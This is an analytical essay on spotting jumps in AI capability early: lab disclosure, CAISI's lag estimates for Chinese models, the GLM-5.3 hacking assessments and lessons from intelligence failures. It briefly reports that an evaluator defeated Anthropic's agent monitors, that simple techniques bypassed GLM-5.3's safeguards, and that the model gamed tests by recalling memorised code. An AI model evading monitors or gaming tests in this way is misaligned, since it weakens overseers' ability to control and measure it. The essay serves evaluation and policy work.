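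Benchmark scores would be the most direct evidence of a jump in capability. Charnock and colleagues suggest two tests: RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which uses long software tasks. A company would report its scores at each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. The major-update trigger is important because, with only the 90-day deadline, Mythos Preview could have gone unreported until after the announcement, as it could under a quarterly rule. Anthropic would have had to report in late February if the trigger had been in place.

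Such a report would have shown a large jump in coding ability. On SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier software test, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, so Mythos Preview failed about a third as many tasks. The early version that staff received in February may have done somewhat worse. A coding score does not directly show that a model can break into a web browser, but Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. A specialist who saw that jump in February would have had good reason to ask about hacking.

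The item on how internal models differ from public ones would have answered the question, since Charnock and colleagues give a leap in offensive cyber capability as an example. It is one of the four items they would put first, because it is useful and takes little effort to report. The others are the safety measures in place, the behaviour the company watches for, and how much of the models' work on training is reviewed by a human expert. For early warning, the list should also have included benchmark scores, because outsiders can compare numbers from one report to the next, whereas a company that describes a difference "broadly" can choose wording that understates it.

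Some of the usage items are also indirect evidence of capability. A company that used to check on its agents every few minutes and now leaves them alone for days must think they have become much more reliable. A sudden shift of computing power towards an internal model suggests that the staff find it valuable. These signs are useful because benchmarks stop showing improvement once models score near the maximum. This happened with The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview already came close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's own tests.

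#### Secrets, racing and cost

Companies have reasons to withhold details of how they divide their computing power or which family a model belongs to, because rivals could work out their research plans and learn about a new model long before release. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies could give such details to regulators first and publish them after a short delay, or publish rounded and relative figures.

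Disclosure could also encourage racing. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to automated research, the others may feel forced to do the same. The suggested remedy is to report the most sensitive figures confidentially to regulators or to outside experts who have signed non-disclosure agreements. That is probably enough to warn a government, but a bank or hospital would then depend on the government to pass the warning on, as it did with Mythos Preview.

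Frequent testing is also a burden, since long agentic tests take a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. However, the leading companies already run these tests when they release a model, and the trigger applies only to major updates. Charnock and colleagues also cite a proposal that the length of a report should depend on how much has changed, so a quarter with few changes would need little more than a confirmation. They have not estimated how much staff and time would be needed, but they expect most of it to be needed at the start.

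Another objection is that companies required to publish what they find may prefer not to look closely. Confidential reviews would reduce the embarrassment, but the regulator would still see the results, so companies would still have some incentive to avoid looking.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate what its models can do, but they consider the temptation weak because regulators can later use a written report against the company. This is their least convincing answer, because a report deters a company only if someone can eventually compare it with the facts, and that may never happen if the company never releases the model.

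### What companies volunteer, and who can check it

Companies already publish more about internal models than the laws require. Anthropic voluntarily published a system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it did not make generally available. OpenAI also chose to warn about its unreleased Astra model in August 2026. That month Anthropic published a new Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, praised it in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) for revealing a lot of alarming information that the company could have withheld, but he added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

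#### Figures on AI-led research

The figures that attract the most attention describe how much of its own research a company has handed to AI. Amodei said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive on average. Both companies have since published broader estimates of how much research their agents complete or lead.

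Such numbers matter for early warning because a company whose models do much of its research may produce the next jump in capability sooner than outsiders expect. But they are easy to misread. Suppose employees who reported a fourfold gain were thinking mainly of the half of their work the model could do. In a project that used to take ten hours, the human half would still take five hours and the rest would take one and a quarter, so the whole project would be only 1.6 times faster. The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide, because much code is routine and deciding which experiment to run takes few lines.

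Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in the system card, where it describes reports from internal users as "inherently subjective". It does not count Mythos Preview as a model that dramatically speeds up research. The model's gains were larger than the earlier trend would predict, but Anthropic attributes them to causes other than AI speeding up research. It is less confident in that conclusion than it was for any earlier model. To test that judgement, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic trained the model.

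Outsiders also cannot recalculate a company's estimate of the share of research tasks its agents complete. The result depends on what the company counts as a task, who decides whether the agent finished it, and which tasks staff chose to hand over. A series of figures is more informative than a single one, as long as the company keeps its definitions the same. If the share doubles within a few months, something has probably changed, even if the true level is uncertain.

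#### Results that anyone can verify

Specific results are much easier to check. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the flaw. The programs' maintainers have fixed both flaws, so any competent programmer can confirm that they existed without access to the model.

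Anthropic could not describe most of the other flaws in April, because attackers would have exploited them before anyone had fixed them. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but even a tiny change to the document would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes its description of a flaw, readers can calculate the description's hash and check that it matches the published one, which confirms that the company had written exactly that text by April.

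This method could be useful well beyond software flaws. For example, a company could publish the hash of an internal model's test results on the day it obtains them and reveal the results months later. Regulators would then know how long the company had waited. The hash would not show whether the results were accurate, whether the company had left out others, or how much human help the model had. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws by itself, but readers cannot verify this.

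### Evaluators inside the laboratory

More thorough checking requires access to the models and the people who use them. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a report on the risks of internal use, the first such assessment to cover several companies. METR published the report on 19 May, six weeks after the Mythos announcement, so it could not have warned the public about that model, though officials could in principle have heard sooner.

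David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had good reason to look for these itself, so Rein's success suggests that an outsider with enough access can find problems that staff have missed and that no written report would contain. Anthropic has also promised to show some external reviewers the passages it removed from the public version of its risk update, and to ask them whether the cuts were justified.

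All of this happened by invitation. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside the laboratories. Kwon and Casper point out a precedent in nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Drug companies also have to send the Food and Drug Administration their plans and results while trials are still under way. In both industries the government can see what happens during the riskiest phase, before the public is exposed.

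Nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, but an evaluator in an AI laboratory would have to judge models whose abilities surprise even their developers. The evaluator would need permission both to run new tests and to read the company's own. Each additional person with access to a model raises the risk that someone steals it. Evaluators who spend years in one company may also come to share its view of what is normal, so there is reason to move them between companies regularly.

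Evaluators' rights would matter as much as their presence at a company, as OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation showed. An evaluator working at Anthropic on 24 February could have tried the new model that week and told CAISI what it could do, almost six weeks before the public announcement. That would have required a law or contract allowing the evaluator to contact the government without asking Anthropic first, and officials with enough time and staff to follow up.

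## How are foreign models measured, and how soon after release?

CAISI's testers usually have to wait until a Chinese company releases a model, because CAISI has no inside access to companies such as DeepSeek or Zhipu. They then download the model, run it on their own servers and estimate how far behind it is in capability. By comparison, an evaluator working inside Anthropic could have told CAISI about Mythos Preview in its first week of use. CAISI took on this work after President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate the leading Chinese models.

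### How test scores become months

A test score alone does not give a lag. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and testers retire them as models outgrow them, so the models of 2024 and 2026 have often taken different tests. CAISI gets round this with a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students and exam questions. The models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ, every task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and

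chance that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer searches for the ability and difficulty scores that best reproduce all the benchmark results. A model that wasn't tested on one benchmark still gets an ability score, because other models were tested on the same tasks it was.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) expresses ability in points, with every 200 points tripling the odds:

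ratio of odds = 3^(difference in points ÷ 200)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time (12.5 ÷ 13.5). On a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58% of the time. CAISI has since described the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which raises the ratio to about 14 but still gives 93% in the first example.

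The last step is to convert the gap in points into a gap in time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI plots these models' scores against their release dates and fits a straight line for each country, starting with OpenAI's o1. On this chart, a Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and the date when American models had the same score.

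V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. If the leading American models went from 800 to 1,260 points in that time, they gained roughly 58 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. Choosing different tests can change the estimated lag by far more.

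### Two months or eight?

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI's results show why the estimated lag was six months longer than that.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% | Yes |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% | No |
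| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% | Yes |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% | Yes |
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% | Yes |

V4 is level or nearly level with Opus 4.6 in the last four rows, but 14 to 17 percentage points behind in the first three. A critic of CAISI could therefore say that the eight-month gap comes mostly from three tests, two of which outsiders cannot inspect.

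CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick tests because V4 did badly on them, but that does not show it chose the right set. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and another evaluator could reasonably give abstract reasoning less weight than science. The calculation also assumes that a single ability applies to every task. V4 is near the frontier in competition mathematics and well behind it in hacking, so its average score of 800 describes neither very well.

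The mathematics scores are also less reassuring for DeepSeek than they look, because all three models are close to the maximum.

Secret tests are harder to defend, since nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench is fair to a model trained in China. CAISI had promised a detailed description but had not published one with the V4 report. The reason to keep the tasks secret is that models remember public ones. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular asked a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Cutting off the internet does not prevent this, because the code is already in the model. Scores on public material can therefore overstate skill, and not only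 for Chinese models, since Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

Secrecy is not the whole explanation for V4's results anyway, because V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from public puzzles. (CAISI ran only some of those puzzles on V4 and estimated the rest with its statistical model.)

GPT-5.5's odds of success are less than the calculated 12.5 times V4's on every benchmark where the ratio can be worked out from overall scores. The largest ratio is about 5, on CTF-Archive-Diamond. This would be expected if the tasks in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a test has one task that V4 always solves, one that it solves half the time and one that it never solves. V4 scores 50%. A model with 12.5 times the odds on each task improves only on the middle one and scores about 64%, so its odds on the whole test are less than twice V4's. The 460-point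 gap therefore describes single tasks of middling difficulty, and the difference users notice across a mixed workload may be much smaller.

CAISI's position inside the Commerce Department is another reason for caution. When the department published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Since CAISI's superiors want that result, it should expect others to check its work, and the British government has done so for cyber capability.

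### Other estimates of the gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones on the institute's own tests. These include 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and the institute's cyber ranges. In the table below, the lag is the time between a model's release and the release of the earlier American model it resembled.

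| Model | Tester and subject | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
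| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The two governments agree closely on GLM-5.2's skill at separate hacking tasks. The lag is longer on The Last Ones, a cyber range where a model has to carry a plan through many steps, but the British testers treat that result as weaker evidence because they have few ranges. They also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the persistence to reach it.

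UK AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so the later figure of 4 to 7 months suggests that open models are catching up. The latest estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is at the upper end of that later range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Both groups compare open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, though the leading open models in these tests were Chinese. Neither estimate conflicts with CAISI's eight-month gap for V4, which covers all five domains.

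A lag in months can also shrink without the follower getting any closer in ability. At 58 points a month, a 460-point gap is a lag of about eight months. If the leaders started gaining 115 points a month and the gap stayed the same, the lag would eventually fall to four months, but the weaker model would be just as far behind on any given task. The gap in points matters more to an official worried about competitiveness. The lag in months matters more to a hospital's security team, because it shows how long the hospital has after a capability first appears in a closed model before it reaches one that any criminal can download.

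All these figures use public release dates. American companies use their models before release, and Chinese companies presumably do too, so the charts show the gap between released products, which may differ by weeks from the gap between the laboratories.

### From release to report

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models came out far too late to help anyone prepare for DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared on 30 September 2025 and covered R1, a later version of R1, and V3.1. By then, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Later evaluations have come out much sooner after a model's release.

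| Model | Release | Assessment published | Publication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 40 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About a week |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
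| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Announced 14 August 2026; weights 28 August | 17 September 2026 | 20 days after the weights |

CAISI works faster than the 253 days for R1 suggest, because most of them had passed before the Action Plan gave it the task. The roughly 40 days for V3.1 are a fairer measure of its speed at the time. The delay was about a month for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2, and about a week for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, so the 36-day delay in evaluating it probably did little harm.

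Testing accounts for only part of the delay. The report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, but NIST (2026) published it on 17 July. CAISI may also share its findings with other agencies before publication, so the publication delay is an upper limit on how long officials waited. Hospitals and foreign governments may have waited the full time.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first model in the table that government testers assessed before anyone could download it. Moonshot launched K3 as an online service and promised to release the weights by 27 July, which gave testers 11 days with the model before criminals could run private copies. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment seven days into that period. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts.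 ExploitBench is a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

This assessment was narrower than CAISI's earlier ones. The testers estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wide. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests they could run. The assessment was still enough for a first warning, because defenders mainly needed to know whether K3 matched Mythos Preview in cyber ability, and it clearly did not.

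### GLM-5.3

The next Chinese model was much closer to Mythos Preview. Its developer, Zhipu AI, calls itself Z.ai outside China, and researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019.

| Date in 2026 | Days from release of the weights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | −14 | Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 and warns of its hacking ability |
| 28 August | 0 | Zhipu releases the weights |
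| 17 September | 20 | CAISI publishes an assessment |
| 29 September | 32 | Anthropic publishes an assessment |
| 2 October | 35 | Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes a note on the older GLM-5.2 |
| 30 October | 63 | The Japanese institute publishes an assessment of GLM-5.3 |

#### The developer's warning

The first warning about GLM-5.3 came from its developer, Zhipu. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Zhipu had deliberately trained the model for this by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. It gave selected security partners access first, which Baptista and Chen of Reuters compare to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia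 AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons.

Zhipu announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology report from the next day. The licence permits commercial use and modification. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, so a small group of hackers would not need one.

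#### What the testers found

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI concluded GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. GLM-5.3 earned about 9.8 of 16 points, or 61%, on ExploitBench. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark and Mythos Preview 57%. The comparison with Mythos Preview is rough, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task for GLM-5.3 and may not have done so in July. Still, the score nearly tripled between the two GLM versions, whose weights came out ten weeks apart.

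Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Abdullahi (2026) summed up the comparison in the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. The Anthropic team also tested the safeguards that Zhipu had spent two weeks strengthening. Simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

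Anthropic competes with Zhipu and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. Its result on safeguards is still plausible, because Irregular's testers reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of their 13 attack scenarios. Stronger refusals would have helped only up to a point, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards altogether, as CAISI noted in its report on GLM-5.2.

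The Japanese assessment came last and best shows how testing can go wrong. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes both notes from Japan's AI safety institute, which is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The first, on 2 October, compared GLM-5.2 with two Claude models and concluded that the spread of advanced exploit-writing to open models was limited. This was a fair reading of GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had already been available to download for five weeks, and CAISI had warned about it 15 days earlier.

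When the institute ran GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. The testers read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an exploit, so it got no credit for anything it might have built. Their software had also recorded the model's reasoning in only 6.4% of its exchanges. They then changed three settings at once so that the software kept the reasoning, passed it back to the model at later steps and explicitly switched on reasoning mode.

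| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the most serious level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, first settings | 0.61 | – |
| GLM-5.3, corrected settings | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2, corrected settings | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |

The corrected score is close to Zhipu's published 8.70. The institute doesn't know which of the three settings mattered most. CAISI guards against this kind of error by using the developer's recommended settings, including those that preserve the model's reasoning, and by first reproducing some of the developer's published scores. These precautions matter because the first Japanese score was too low by a factor of nearly 14 and would have falsely reassured people about the model's capability.

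ExploitBench ran V8 without the barriers that a real browser puts around it, so a successful exploit would not by itself take over someone's computer. The flaws were also already public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them. The benchmark therefore shows that the model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, which is a serious problem for anyone slow to install updates, but not that it can find new flaws.

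Irregular used a broader test that required models to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 looks less than five months behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits and perhaps eight months behind the leaders at running a whole attack. Epoch AI's figure for cyber skills in general, six to seven months, falls between the two.

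#### Was the warning in time?

Zhipu's announcement came two weeks before anyone could download the model. It met most of the definition of an early warning, though a sceptic could have dismissed it as a company boasting about its product. Independent confirmation came no earlier than 20 days after Zhipu released the weights. CAISI could have tested the model sooner only with Zhipu's help, because Zhipu, unlike Moonshot, limited early access to chosen partners.

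It is not known whether CAISI assessed the model before it was first misused, and it may never be, because people who run the model on their own computers leave no record with Zhipu. The Japanese institute notes that attackers have already installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud servers, so the danger is real, but it does not say when this model was first used in an attack.

Lag estimates alone could have given a much earlier warning. On 17 July, CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities matched those of a model released four months earlier. Adding four months to 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gives early August for a comparable open model. GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, so a reader who made this calculation on 17 July would have had 42 days of lead time. The choice of domain matters, because a reader who used the general eight-month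 lag from the V4 report would have expected the model in December, months after its actual release.

The calculation worked partly by luck. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate of four to seven months whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. By Epoch AI's measure, even GLM-5.3 did not quite match that jump. But a security team can decide to finish its most urgent repairs by the end of the summer without an exact date.

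### Signs before release

Foreign models usually can't be measured until they are released, so any earlier information about them is valuable. Chinese developers publish a good deal in advance. DeepSeek previewed R1 two months before releasing it, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks before releasing the weights.

These self-reported scores are more trustworthy than the comparisons that companies draw from them. Someone would almost certainly notice if a company misstated its score on a public test, but the company can easily choose which tests to mention. Zhipu's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 held up when others tested it. But Zhipu had also placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, and CAISI found it well behind even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. DeepSeek's claim to be two months behind followed the same pattern.

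Some developers test models in public under a false name so that the company's name doesn't influence people's opinions. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Zhipu tested GLM-5.3-Flash, another model in the series, anonymously as "Ox Alpha" before confirming in late August that the model was its own. An analyst who tries such a model can tell that a capable new system exists, but not necessarily who developed it or whether its weights will be public.

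Tracking large training runs would have given little warning of GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. The jump in hacking ability between June and August therefore came from later training, including the practice on cyber tasks. Under the compute rules, that training would at best have counted as a modest addition to an already known model.

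#### Distillation traffic

American companies' private logs may contain signs that a foreign developer is distilling their models. To distil a model, a developer has to send it many questions and collect the answers. The company's servers record what was asked, when and from which account, so distillation can show up as thousands of accounts sending similar requests faster than any ordinary customer would.

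In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day. If Anthropic was right about who was behind the accounts, it knew before MiniMax's release that a new model was coming and which skills the company wanted it to have.

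An earlier sign of this sort came before DeepSeek released R1. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in autumn 2024.

The number of exchanges shows how much effort a company made, but it is weak evidence of how much its model learned. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the text on which it trained V3. Even so small a collection could matter a great deal if it were well chosen, because developers use far less data after pre-training than during it, and DeepSeek began turning its base model into R1 with only thousands of readable examples. DeepSeek could also have used the exchanges for some other purpose, such as comparing Claude's answers with those of its own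 models.

Inferring distillation from a finished model is harder still. A model can sound like Claude because its developer deliberately trained it on Claude's answers, or because the web pages it trained on contain many of them. Strong reasoning is not proof of distillation either, since DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a model can develop it without a teacher model.

Outsiders cannot examine the logs, and the companies that hold them have commercial reasons to say that Chinese rivals copy their models. Still, a sudden surge of questions about exploit-writing from accounts linked to one laboratory would give officials a reason to prepare a test before that laboratory's next release. But the incident-reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois do not cover distillation, so CAISI would hear of the surge only if the company chose to report it.

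## Why do visible signs go unheeded, and what would change that?

If an American company told CAISI that accounts linked to a Chinese laboratory had begun sending thousands of questions about exploit-writing, the message would arrive among benchmark scores, product launches, rumours and warnings about other laboratories, most of which turn out not to matter. People who study surprise attacks have written about this problem since the 1960s, and much of what they found applies to AI.

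### Signals and noise

The classic account is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year before the attack of 7 December 1941. That October they translated Tokyo's request that its consulate in Honolulu divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack, the request looked like preparation for a bombing raid, but at the time Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, and officers took it as another example of Japanese thoroughness. Wohlstetter called the clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory material "noise". She concluded that Washington had plenty of signals but could not pick them out from the noise.

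A warning can also fail after it arrives. On 27 November Washington told its Pacific commanders that war might be close. General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, thought sabotage was the most likely local danger, so he lined up his aircraft close together where guards could watch them. He reported that he had prepared for sabotage, and nobody in Washington corrected him.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that decision-makers cause intelligence failures more often than collectors or analysts do, because they are busy and read new evidence in the light of policies they have already chosen. Betts also thought that some failures are inevitable, since most remedies for one kind of error make another kind more likely. If analysts assume the worst, for example, they raise more false alarms and officials stop listening. Israel prepared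 in the spring of 1973 for an Egyptian attack that did not come, which made it easier to dismiss similar signs that October, when Egypt and Syria did attack.

Military history is only a partial guide to AI. Japan hid its fleet, and a government can call off an attack at the last moment, so even an analyst who read the evidence perfectly might have made a wrong prediction. Chinese developers mostly advertise what they have built and often let anyone download it. An analyst who doubts their claims can then test the model, which is not possible with a foreign government's intentions. But there is an enormous amount of material, and Betts's point about prior beliefs also applies to AI. An official who believed in 2024 that chip controls were holding China back had a reason to dismiss DeepSeek-V2 as hype.

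### How many alarms would be right?

Warning signs can get lost among the many models released. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, an average of about 150 a year. Only 31 had published safety results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had them by launch. Analysts can therefore rarely use published results to judge on release day whether one of these models is dangerous.

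Suppose that three of those 150 models matter, in the sense that a senior official ought to hear about them at once. An analyst screens every release by reading the announcement and running a few quick tests. Suppose also that this screen catches 90% of the models that matter and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. All these rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. In an average year:

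correct alarms = 3 × 0.90 = 2.7

false alarms = 147 × 0.05 ≈ 7.4

share of alarms that are right = 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 7.4) ≈ 27%

Even with a good screen, an official would get about ten alarms a year, and seven would be false, because important models are so rare. If ten models a year mattered instead of three, 56% of the same screen's alarms would be correct.

A slower, more thorough test of the flagged models helps a great deal. The table below assumes that this test confirms 95% of the important models that were flagged and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. The last column shows what happens if the analyst also makes the first screen more sensitive, so that it catches more of the important models but also flags more of the others.

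| | Screen alone | Screen, then full test | More sensitive screen, then full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important models the screen catches | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Other models it wrongly flags | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Full tests a year | None | 10 | 25 |
| Alarms that reach officials each year | 10 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Share of those alarms that are right | 27% | 78% | 56% |
| Important models missed | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 7 | About 1 in 14 |

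The full test cuts false alarms from about seven a year to fewer than one, but it also rejects a few correct alarms. A more sensitive screen halves the misses but adds more false alarms and 15 more full tests a year. Twenty-five tests a year would be about one every two weeks. By comparison, CAISI has published six assessments of Chinese models since September 2025.

The calculation also assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If both use public problems, a model that has memorised the answers can pass both without having the capability they test for. If the full test wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, the share of correct alarms in the middle column would drop from 78% to 41%. This is another reason to keep some of CAISI's tasks secret.

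A screen misses companies that nobody is watching. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. SemiAnalysis counted releases from nine companies that were already prominent. A similar list drawn up in summer 2023 would probably have left out DeepSeek, which was a few months old and had released nothing.

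### A national monitoring centre

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who used to manage the CIA's collection of published Chinese scientific material, told senators in December 2023 that the United States had no lasting effort to follow Chinese AI. They said the existing work was "short-term, sporadic, and forgotten" within days of publication. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), they proposed a national centre to track rivals' progress from public sources. They argued that without it Washington could not judge how fast American developers needed to go, or how much they could slow down for safety.

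China has had such a system since 1956. By Hannas and Chang's figures, it employs about 100,000 people, while the United States probably has fewer than 100 analysts who know both Chinese and the relevant science. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the Chinese staff follow science worldwide and the American figure includes only China specialists. Still, 100 people are very few to cover every field of Chinese science and technology.

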